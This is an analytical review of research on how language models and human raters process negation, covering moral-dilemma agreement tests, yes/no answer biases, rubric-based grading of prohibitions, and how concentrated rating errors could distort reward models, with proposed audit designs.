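Models can also mishandle a "not" when people ask them for opinions. In *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, Elkins and Chun (2026) had 16 models judge 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and has just done a job for a store that would be easy to rob. The model then received either "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery" or the same sentence with "should not", and had to agree or disagree. Each model judged each sentence 30 times.

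On the paper's measure, four small open-weight models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, endorsed the acts 24% of the time when the sentence said "should" and 77% of the time when it said "should not". Eight commercial models from US companies rose from 25% to 34%. Much of the small models' increase comes from the scoring, rather than from approving of an act because someone said it was wrong. The test also measures opinions about other people's choices, so it does not show whether a model would obey a prohibition itself.

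### How disagreeing counts as endorsing

Elkins and Chun count an answer as endorsing the robbery if it agrees that the repairman should rob the store or disagrees that he should not. A model with a stable opinion should therefore have the same endorsement rate for both sentences. If it agrees with "should" 60% of the time, it would agree with "should not" 40% of the time and disagree the other 60%, so its endorsement rate would be 60% for both.

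The 77% figure means only that the small models disagreed with 77% of the "should not" sentences. They agreed with the other 23%, and with 24% of the "should" sentences.

A signed measure shows which way a model's answers are inconsistent. If p₀ is the share of "should" sentences a model agrees with and p₁ is the share of "should not" sentences, the measure is

p₀ + p₁ − 1

It is zero for a consistent model, positive for one that agrees with both sentences too often, and negative for one that disagrees with both too often.

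| Models | Agreed with "should" (p₀) | Agreed with "should not" (p₁) | p₀ + p₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight | 24% | 23% | −0.53 |
| US commercial | 25% | 66% | −0.09 |
| Chinese commercial | 37% | 79% | +0.16 |

The Chinese models endorsed the action 37% of the time when the sentence used "should" and 21% of the time when it used "should not". Endorsement should not change with the wording, although an earlier version of the paper described this drop as a change in the correct direction. These models were a little too ready to agree with both sentences.

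*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit, covers 23 models and 39,975 answers. It reports a rise from 29% to 80% for small open-weight models, which gives a signed score of −0.51. Several models have identical or nearly identical scores in the two papers, so the papers probably share data, and the second does not independently confirm the first.

### Whether the small models missed the "not"

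Elkins and Chun think the most straightforward explanation is that words such as "rob" trigger a response before the model has fully processed the "not". In their companion audit, they make the stronger claim that models attend to "rob the store" and ignore the "not". Such negation blindness would produce equal agreement with both sentences, and the small models' averages are close to that. A blind model that rejects robbery would read "should not rob" as "should rob" and disagree, and the scoring would count that disagreement as an endorsement of robbery.

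Naysaying, a habit of disagreeing whatever the statement says, also predicts equal rates, because a model that disagrees with three-quarters of all sentences will do so however they are worded. The three dilemmas the paper describes in detail are more informative than the averages. The figures below are for the small open-weight models.

| Act | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Blindness predicts for "should not" |
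|---|---|---|---|
| Rob the store | 52% | 0% | 52% |
| Fire on a building with terrorists and civilians inside | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Give the only dose of a drug to a young father in prison | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the robbery case, the models treated the two sentences very differently, so they can't have ignored the "not". Naysaying fits better, since they always disagreed with "should not" and disagreed with "should" about half the time. But it may not apply to all four models, because two could have consistently supported the robbery while the other two rejected both sentences.

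The exact robbery percentages deserve little weight. In the same results, the US models disagreed with "should not rob" 98% of the time but always agreed that the repairman should not save his daughter if it meant robbing the store. Those figures would require a large swing from every US model, yet GPT-5.1 showed no swing on financial dilemmas in Elkins and Chun's companion audit.

In the military case, the small models' measured endorsement of firing was 100% with both sentences. To get that result, they had to agree with "should fire" and disagree with "should not fire", as a coherent judge who wanted the soldier to fire would. A model that ignored the negation would have agreed with both, so the earlier version of the paper was wrong to conclude that the small models had ignored it.

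Blindness could explain the answers in the drug case, but so could guessing, or an even split between models that favour the father and models that favour the other patient. It does not explain the other two cases, and the patterns of answers differ greatly even though the averages, 24% and 23%, are nearly equal. Blindness could still explain some of the answers to the other 11 dilemmas.

Disagreeing with both sentences can be reasonable. In another dilemma, a parent in poverty must choose between a well-paid job making weapons and a low-paid job that suits their pacifist values. Someone who thinks either choice is acceptable might disagree both that the parent should take the weapons job and that they should not. The models could not answer "either". Elkins and Chun accept that their sentences are not strict logical equivalents, and they deliberately chose dilemmas without obvious answers.

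### What the models' explanations showed

The models also had to explain each decision in a short paragraph. People read 198 of the responses and coded whether each endorsed the act. The agree/disagree measure overcounted endorsement by 38%, and in 13% of the responses the explanation contradicted the decision. For example, a model might disagree that the repairman should not rob the store and then explain why robbery is wrong.

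In the human coding, the rate of real endorsement for negated sentences was between 32% and 36% in all three groups of models, so the large gap between the small models and the others nearly disappeared. These rates are rough because the 198 responses are split across three groups and four wordings, but they are much better evidence of what the models supported than the agree/disagree answers are.

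The third and fourth wordings were longer, and the fourth was especially hard to score. It said that the repairman should not save his daughter if it meant he had to rob the store. Small models nearly always disagreed, and because disagreement counted as endorsing the act, their endorsement rate was about 100% across the dilemmas. But disagreeing may only express a wish to save the daughter. The coders found that, with this wording, 45.6% of the answers counted as endorsements actually opposed the act or refused to take a side.

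The explanations don't show whether the models were blind or naysaying, since either could lead a model to write "disagree" and then condemn the robbery. The required format also put the decision first, so the explanation may justify the answer without showing how the model reached it.

Coding by hand is slow, so Elkins and Chun also tried having a language model code the responses. It could not replace the human coders because it never used the abstention categories. It coded abstentions as support or opposition instead, the same error that the agree/disagree format produces.

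Model judges did much better in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026). The models being tested stated their decisions in their own words, and judges from two model families then recorded which course of action each response chose, if any. The judges agreed 99.3% of the time and never recorded opposite choices for the same response. Their task was easier because they only had to report a stated decision, not reconcile a decision with an explanation that contradicted it. Two judges can also share errors, although a small human check of difficult cases found the recorded choices similarly stable.

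### Saying "no" to both sides without a "not"

Huang also found that models can reject both sides of a question when neither side contains a "not". He asked ten recent models about 20 moral dilemmas, using pairs of questions that were identical except that one asked if the model approved of an action and the other asked if it opposed the action. On the same signed measure, applied to "yes" answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without reasoning. It almost always said "no" to both questions, which missing a "not" can't explain.

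Huang swapped the order of "yes" and "no" in the prompt and traced −0.70 of this score to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position as the second option. The prompt in Elkins and Chun's study always listed "agree" before "disagree", so the small models may have had a similar preference for the word "disagree" or for the second position. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgements.

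A model that scores near zero can still have a habit of favouring one answer. GPT-5.6 Luna scored −0.08 when the options were "yes" and "no". When Huang replaced those words with the labels A and B, and balanced the labels and their order, the model favoured whichever option meant "yes" by 0.42.

These habits had the most effect when a model was nearly undecided, and almost none when it strongly favored one answer. Their effect should therefore be larger in dilemmas without obvious answers. This could also explain why the swings in Elkins and Chun's study were about twice as large for financial dilemmas as for medical ones, if the models favored one answer more strongly in the medical dilemmas.

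People are inconsistent in this way too, but apparently less so. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave people and four models everyday moral questions and their inverses. The models leaned towards "no" by 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for people, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The researchers suspect that training chatbots to behave well introduces or strengthens the bias. Neither of Elkins and Chun's audits included people, so it is unclear how consistent people would be on those 14 dilemmas.

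#### Evidence of the opposite habit

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it with questions about legal texts. Braun worded the questions in different ways, asking whether a clause was valid or void, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed that it was valid. Braun concluded that in English the models leaned towards "no" regardless of what "no" meant.

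The data do not support this for the "disagree" questions. Braun compared how often the model answered "no" to these questions with how often it had chosen "void". But a model that chose "valid" for a clause should answer "no" when asked if it disagrees, so the right comparison is with "valid". The signed measure avoids this problem because it uses only the two rates of "yes" answers. The table applies it to Braun's 3,394 English questions.

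| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Signed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.02 |

Four of the five models answered "yes" to both questions too often, which is acquiescence. GPT-4o was almost perfectly balanced on average, but it could still have made errors on individual questions that cancelled out.

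The same models can lean toward "yes" or "no" depending on how the question is worded. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about choices such as what to name a cat, and tested both options for each choice. When asked "Is Luna the better choice?" in a prompt that listed both names, the models said "yes" 31% of the time on average. When asked "Should I go with Luna?", they said "yes" 71% of the time. Adding the rates for the two options and subtracting 1 gives −0.38 for the first question and +0.42 for the second.

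A model could reasonably say "no" to both names because neither is better, or "yes" to both because either would do. But Parikh required one-word answers, so could not tell a "no" from a refusal to choose. Naysaying in Elkins and Chun's study may likewise be partly a response to questions with no good answer, rather than a fixed habit of the models.

### Models that reason before deciding

Most of the models in Elkins and Chun's study had to give their decision before writing anything else. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 could think first, and it was much more consistent than the version without reasoning. The endorsement swing, the gap between a model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four wordings, was 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without.

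This measure tends to overstate inconsistency, because chance differences between the four rates can only widen the gap. Correcting for this lowered Gemini 3 Flash's swing from 0.18 to 0.07. But chance can't explain the large swings, which remained when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' answers.

Reasoning does not always help as much. In Elkins and Chun's companion audit, the reasoning version of Kimi K2 had a swing of 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the standard version. Reasoning also made some models less consistent on some dilemmas. The versions may also differ in their training.

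Grok may have improved because reasoning weakened a tendency to choose a particular answer, rather than because it helped the model process "not". In Huang's study, reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero even on questions without negation.

### Items that would separate the explanations

A better test would add acts that are clearly good or clearly bad, and sentences that reject an act without using "not". Each explanation would then predict a different set of answers.

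| Sentence | Coherent | Blind to "not" | Acquiescent | Naysaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They should return the lost wallet. | Agree | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| They should not return the lost wallet. | Disagree | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| They should poison the well. | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| They should not poison the well. | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| They should leave the well alone. | Agree | Agree | Agree | Disagree |

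The last two sentences are the most useful pair because a blind model would disagree with the first of the two and agree with the second, while a naysaying model would disagree with both. The wallet sentences are needed too, because a model that had trouble with "not" for another reason, such as guessing, could also do worse on the fourth sentence than on the fifth.

A model could pass a test that uses only clear cases and still say "no" to both sides of a dilemma, because models rarely show acquiescence or naysaying when they have a firm view. The dilemmas therefore need sentences without "not" too. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) show one way to write these in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. For each of 239 political statements, they had one version negated with "not" and another that reversed the meaning without it, usually by changing the main verb. They also swapped the order of the answer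 options, and counted a model's opinion as reliable only if it stayed consistent across all these changes.

Researchers should also let models answer that either choice is acceptable, to distinguish naysaying from a considered refusal to take sides. For the robbery dilemma, they could start by adding one sentence, "They should leave the store alone." If a model disagrees with both this and "They should rob the store", negation can't be the cause, because neither sentence contains "not".

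## People who check model answers against negated criteria

People and models also have to process "not" when they rate other models' answers. Developers use these ratings to compare and train models. They often give raters a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and some of the criteria are negative. For example, *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) recommends, in its prompt for generating rubrics, the form "The response does not ..." for criteria that guard against particular failures.

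A rater with matching bias would tend to credit answers that contain what a criterion forbids. This prediction is an inference from the card task. No known study has examined matching bias in people or models that rate model outputs, so the best available evidence is about related questions, such as how people verify negative sentences and how often raters overlook violations of instructions of any kind.

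### Finding the item and reversing the verdict

Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, give the example of a model that has to write two sentences without the letter "e". Its answer includes "A fox hops near a lone tree." A rater has to look for an "e" and, on finding one, conclude that the criterion is not met, whereas finding one would show that the answer met a criterion requiring the letter.

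Matching bias should do no harm while the rater is looking for the letter, and may even help, because the criterion names what to look for. It would do harm if the rater also treated the match between the criterion and the answer as a reason to pass the answer. The card task ends too early to show whether people do this.

In truth-table tasks, which are closer to rating, people were more likely to judge a case irrelevant if it contained none of the named items. A rater who did the same might mark a compliant answer "not applicable" instead of giving it credit.

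Raters can also make errors unrelated to the word "not". Suppose a client wants a meeting summary that does not mention the budget. The table shows how three kinds of faulty rater would judge a summary that mentions the budget and one that leaves it out, under the client's criterion and its opposite.

| Criterion | Summary | Correct verdict | Blind to "not" | Overlooks the budget | Passes everything |
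|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the budget | Mentions it | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| Mentions the budget | Leaves it out | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Does not mention the budget | Mentions it | Not met | Met | Met | Met |
| Does not mention the budget | Leaves it out | Met | Not met | Met | Met |

All three pass the summary that breaks the client's instruction, so a count of missed violations cannot show which mistake a rater is making. Most of the published figures are such counts.

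### How people verify and remember negative sentences

In 1972, Herbert Clark and William Chase had people judge whether sentences such as "The star isn't above the plus" were true of a picture. People were slower with negative sentences than with affirmative ones, and slowest when the negative sentence was true. Clark and Chase proposed that people first compare the picture with the statement inside the negation, "the star is above the plus", and then allow for the "not". Patricia Carpenter and Marcel Just developed a similar account in 1975. If the star is above the plus, the inner statement matches the picture, and people can quickly answer that the negative sentence is false. If the plus is on top, the mismatch takes extra work. *The role of motor inhibition in implicit negation processing* (Montalti, Calbi and colleagues, 2024) reports that later research also found more errors with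 negative sentences.

The sentence "It does not mention the budget" is false of a summary that mentions the budget and true of one that complies. If rating works like judging sentences against pictures, people should recognise a violation faster than they confirm compliance. This counts somewhat against the prediction from matching bias, since a match with the named item seems to help people reject the sentence. The comparison is loose, however, because the pictures contained two symbols and could be inspected quickly, while a forbidden item may be hard to find in a long answer.

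Survey researchers have a related problem when respondents agree with both "The staff are friendly" and "The staff are not friendly". In 2008 Scott Swain, Danny Weathers and Ronald Niedrich examined three possible causes of wrong answers to reversed items: carelessness, acquiescence and the difficulty of verifying the statement. Their explanation drew on the research with sentences and pictures. In a 2012 review, Bert Weijters and Hans Baumgartner distinguish items that contain a "not" from items that reverse the meaning of the scale. For example, "The staff are rude" reverses "The staff are friendly" without negation. Respondents who get both kinds of item wrong probably do so for a reason other than matching.

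Memory is another possible source of error. Maciuszek, Polak and Sekulak (2019), in *There is no item vs. I wish there were an item*, played 168 psychology students a two-minute recording of someone describing a newly bought house. The speaker said that six items were in the house and six others were not. The students later saw a list of these 12 items and six the speaker had never mentioned, and marked which ones the speaker had said were there. The figures below are for students who heard plain negatives, such as "There are no chairs in the house".

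| What the speaker said about the item | Marked present after 5 minutes | Marked present after a week |
|---|---|---|
| It was there | 83% | 59% |
| It was not there | 15% | 49% |
| Nothing | 22% | 36% |

After a week, students were more likely to remember an item as present if the speaker had said it was absent than if the speaker had never mentioned it. They may have remembered hearing about the chairs but forgotten what the speaker said about them, which would fit a rate so close to 50%. The error probably didn't depend on the word "not". Other students heard sentences that conveyed absence without it, such as a wish that there were a fireplace, and after a week they wrongly marked 48% of the absent items as present.

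This could affect people who read long guidelines at the start of a project and then rate from memory. It matters much less for a rater who has the criterion on screen, since after five minutes the students were, if anything, better at rejecting items the speaker had denied than items the speaker had never mentioned. The small human check of the WISE instructions also suggests that people understand negative requirements when they can read them.

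### How often raters miss violations

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of people and models as raters. It covers 842 instructions and 6,011 answers, with human labels for every constraint in each instruction. The researchers report F1 scores, which combine the share of real violations that a rater finds with the share of reported violations that are real.

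| Rater | F1 on followed constraints | F1 on violated constraints |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Part of the gap between the columns arises because the answers followed about three-quarters of the constraints, and the same error rate gives a lower F1 score for the rarer category. A rater who misjudged 11% of each kind of constraint would score about 0.92 on followed constraints and 0.80 on violated ones. People scored only a little below 0.80 on violations. The gap for the weaker models is far too large to explain this way, and they seem to pass answers too readily. Lee and colleagues likewise found model raters less reliable on the 98 of 653 constraints in their benchmark that an answer had broken or only partly met.

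Neither study reports prohibitions separately, so a tendency to pass everything could explain the results without any special difficulty with "not". *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) does separate them. Models drafted research proposals under fixed constraints, such as a budget limit or a ban on some method, while the user kept asking for improvements. People and a model rater both labelled 486 constraints in the resulting proposals. People marked 27 as violated, while the model rater marked none as violated but 26 as "stretched".

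Across a larger set of proposals, the model raters reported violations in 2.5% of checks on prohibitions, the lowest rate among the eight kinds of constraint. The highest was 19.8%, for limits on resources. The raters may have missed broken prohibitions, or the proposals may have rarely broken them. Human labels for each kind of constraint would show which explanation is right.

The human labels also have problems. Three people who rated the same 55 proposals found 31, 46 and 86 violations. They also didn't see the closing checklists in which models claimed to have respected each constraint, which the model raters did see. Of the 229 checklist constraints that a model rater judged stretched or broken, 223 were marked as respected. These claims may therefore explain some of the model raters' leniency.

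Other studies found that model raters were strict. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), model raters agreed with human experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts thought an answer had failed a criterion. They agreed less often when the experts thought it had passed, so they may catch failures partly because they tend to mark criteria "not met". Whether a model rater misses violations seems to depend heavily on the model, the task and the scoring.

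*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of models that grade university-level mathematical proofs, comes closest to testing this directly. It compares an ordinary rubric with a course-specific one that adds a ban on advanced methods. One grader's leniency rate, the share of bad proofs it passed, was 74.8% with the ordinary rubric and 72.1% with the ban. This grader may have ignored the ban, but it already passed most bad proofs, so its general leniency could explain the result without any failure to process the negation. Another grader consistently penalised advanced methods. A third, DeepSeek-V3, became stricter overall, and the share of acceptable proofs it rejected rose from 12.3% to 16.1%.

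### A correct explanation with the wrong verdict

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) describe an error that looks more like a failure to reverse the verdict. While checking their set-up, they gave model raters a criterion that an answer meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. The test answer contained only questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the answer asked follow-up questions and should therefore fail, then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the answer but gave no explanation.

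Haiku identified the fault and its consequence for the verdict, so it had not missed the negation. It seems to have used "met" to mean that the fault was present. But both models also passed a good answer that asked no questions, and Haiku explained that one correctly too. A rater who ignored "not", or who consistently confused the two meanings of "met", would have failed that answer. This was a single invented item, so it shows that the error happens but not how often.

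### Credit for repeating the right words

The evidence that model raters respond to shared wording is better when no negation is involved. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), three people and GPT-5.6 Sol checked answers from assistants that had to use facts from a group chat. The model never credited a fact that most of the people thought was missing. But it withheld credit in 14.2% of its checks on facts from the chat where most of the people gave credit, typically because the answer paraphrased the fact instead of using the rubric's words.

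*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) reports the opposite error, in which models give a passage too much credit for containing the right words. Many models labelled random or irrelevant passages as relevant after words from a search query were inserted into them. In *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), however, adding the query or its keywords had little or no effect on two model raters.

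A rater who relies on shared words will misapply a negated criterion such as "does not mention the budget", because the summaries that fail it are the ones that contain the word "budget". None of these experiments tested for this error. A model could use shared wording to judge relevance and still reverse its verdict correctly when the criterion contains "not".

Some errors in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) look similar, though they involve no negation. One coding rubric required the programmer to merge similar tests into a single parameterized test. GPT-5.4 found some tests of the kind the rubric named and passed the code, overlooking other repetitive tests that broke the rule. The researchers chose such cases to illustrate types of error, so the cases don't show how common this type is.

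### What rating errors do to a reward model

Developers often train a reward model on raters' choices between pairs of answers. The reward model learns to score answers, and they then train a language model to write answers that score highly. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

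Suppose two summaries are equally good except that A leaves out the budget, as the client asked, and B mentions it. If raters wrongly prefer B in a share *e* of such pairs, the gap in scores that best fits their choices is

score of A − score of B = ln((1 − e) / e)

With 5% errors, the gap is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or 2.94. With 20% errors it is 1.39, and with 50% it is zero.

The effect on the language model depends on how hard developers train it to raise its score. A common method penalizes the model for drifting from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that the original model wrote A and B equally often.

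| Raters who prefer B | Gap in scores | Writes A after training, β = 1 | Writes A after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 95% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 80% | 94% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | −0.41 | 40% | 31% |

As long as most raters are right, harder training can make up for their mistakes. When half are wrong, it changes nothing, and when more than half are wrong, it makes the model worse than the raters. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that such training is robust to erroneous rewards. The calculation supports this claim when errors are spread evenly across all kinds of comparison, but not when they are concentrated on prohibitions.

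Suppose raters judge 10,000 comparisons, 1,000 of which depend on whether an answer obeys a prohibition, and get 500 wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, raters are wrong on 5% of the prohibition comparisons, and the reward model still learns a reward gap of 2.94 in favour of obeying prohibitions. If all 500 errors fall on the prohibition comparisons, raters are right only half the time there, and the gap is zero. Both sets of ratings are 95% accurate overall, so the usual accuracy check would not reveal the difference. Collecting more ratings from the same people would not help either.

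The damage could spread further because a reward model does not learn a separate rule for every kind of instruction. Suppose the better answer in the other 9,000 comparisons is always the one that contains what the instruction names. A reward model could then predict most of the choices by rewarding answers that repeat the instruction's words. Only the comparisons with prohibitions provide evidence against this shortcut, and errors concentrated in those comparisons remove that evidence. The language model could end up with a strong matching bias even if no individual rater had one.

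Whether this happens in practice is unknown. Wen and colleagues found that reward models were poor at ranking answers by how well they followed instructions. None of their rankings had a correlation above 0.2 with the correct ranking, compared with 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.76 for people. But that result covers every kind of constraint, and the reward models could have done badly for many other reasons.

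### A four-cell audit

Auditors can test whether a group of raters has the problem by using pairs of answers that differ only in whether they contain some item, such as a summary with and without one sentence about the budget. Some raters judge both answers against "mentions the budget", and others judge both against "does not mention the budget", which gives the four combinations in the earlier table. Each rater should see only one version of the criterion, so that no one notices the contrast.

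We can calculate a version of the matching index from these results. For each of the two criteria, we subtract the share of answers that raters pass when the item is absent from the share they pass when it is present. The average of the two differences is 0 for a perfect rater and 1 for a rater who always ignores "not". The next table compares two imaginary raters who each make a different kind of mistake a quarter of the time.

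| Share of answers passed | Blind to "not" | Overlooks the budget |
|---|---|---|
| "Mentions the budget", and it does | 100% | 75% |
| "Mentions the budget", but it doesn't | 0% | 0% |
| "Does not mention the budget", but it does | 25% | 25% |
| "Does not mention the budget", and it doesn't | 75% | 100% |
| Matching index | 0.25 | 0 |

Both raters miss a quarter of the broken prohibitions, but only blindness to the negation raises the index. A general habit of passing or failing answers also leaves it at zero. The index can't distinguish guessing whenever a criterion contains "not" from being blind half the time, because both give 0.5. Raters should therefore also point to the words that decided their verdict. A blind rater would cite the sentence about the budget to justify passing the summary. With 100 answers in each cell, a rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a small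 audit could detect a serious problem but not a slight one.

An audit should convert every reply into "item present" or "item absent", or into "pass" or "fail", before comparing them. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes a mistake in an earlier version of its test of model raters. One wording asked whether a statement was correct and another asked whether it contained errors, so "yes" meant opposite things, and raters that answered both correctly looked inconsistent. The researchers suspected the test because the apparent inconsistency was almost the same for every model.

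Bellibatlu and colleagues also gave each model the same prompt twice to measure how often it disagreed with itself. Even harmless changes of wording had an effect beyond this noise. On factual questions, a set of changes that included replacing "factually correct" with "accurate" lowered agreement by about 6 percentage points. A small difference between affirmative and negated criteria may therefore come from the change in wording rather than from the negation. A third version that makes the same demand without "not", such as "leaves out the budget", would help to show whether it does.

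For pairs of answers, the audit should also include a condition with no instruction about the budget. Raters might prefer the summary that mentions the budget because it is more informative, and this would look like matching bias if they compared the summaries only under the prohibition.

### Asking whether the item is present

The simplest remedy is to ask raters "Does the summary mention the budget?" and have a program turn "yes" into a failed criterion. The rater still has to look for the item but no longer has to reverse the answer. Several rubric systems already work roughly this way. *Autorubric* (2026) labels each criterion as describing something desirable or undesirable, and asks the model only whether that thing is present. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, likewise instructs model raters to decide only whether the answer contains the fault.

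Model raters have done fairly well with such questions:

- In *One Assistant, Many Memories*, the rubric described each possible failure and the model recorded whether it had occurred. The model caught every failure that most of the human raters found, and wrongly reported a failure in just under 5% of checks. The reported figures imply only about 14 real failures, however, so a miss rate of up to about 20% would be compatible with the result.
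- For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters decided whether an answer was an instance of a given violation. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time.
- Yoon and colleagues used a model to check for repeated answers to their negated questions, and its verdicts closely tracked human ones.

None of these studies compared the method with the negated wording, so they show that it is workable but not that it is better. The argument for it is mainly logical, since a program that reverses a verdict will do so every time.

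Some developers reword criteria so that meeting one is always good, even when this adds a negation. For example, a prompt in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) has a model change "Recommends an unsafe treatment" to "Does not recommend an unsafe treatment". This makes scores easy to add up, but the rater has to check whether the answer recommends an unsafe treatment and then reverse the result. The same prompt also has the model change "Fails to mention the recommended dose range" to "Mentions the recommended dose range", which is sensible because it removes a negation.

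Asking about faults can also confuse raters because a good answer now gets a "no". The grading prompt in *RubricHub* (2026) includes an example to prevent this. In it, a rater checks an accurate answer against the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information" and should record that the criterion is not met. The word "fails" makes the example unnecessarily hard. A plain question, such as whether the answer contains a false statement, would avoid both the hidden negative and the word "met", which seems to have confused Haiku.

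The person who writes the criterion should also decide in advance what counts as present, and has to state it in the question. Kruthof did not use a word search to check for forbidden terms, because a proposal may repeat the prohibition or say that it will not use the forbidden method. Similarly, a summary that says "We have left out the budget, as you asked" mentions the budget, and whether that breaks the instruction depends on what the client wanted.

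### Repeating the judgement

Developers can also have a model judge each answer several times and keep only the cases where it always gives the same verdict. *CompOrca* (2026) used a model to judge five times whether each answer complied with the request. The model agreed with human labels on 83.3% of all 450 answers after one pass, and on 92.0% of the 300 answers where all five verdicts were the same. This filtering removes unstable judgements, along with many of the hard cases. It would not remove a consistent misreading of "not", because the model would give the same wrong verdict each time.

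Using several different models has the same weakness if they share the mistake. Han and Kim rewrote the parts of their rubrics that five model raters disagreed about. For summaries of news articles, agreement among the raters then rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. A developer who rewrites a negated criterion should therefore check the new version against answers whose correct verdict is known, including some that break the prohibition.
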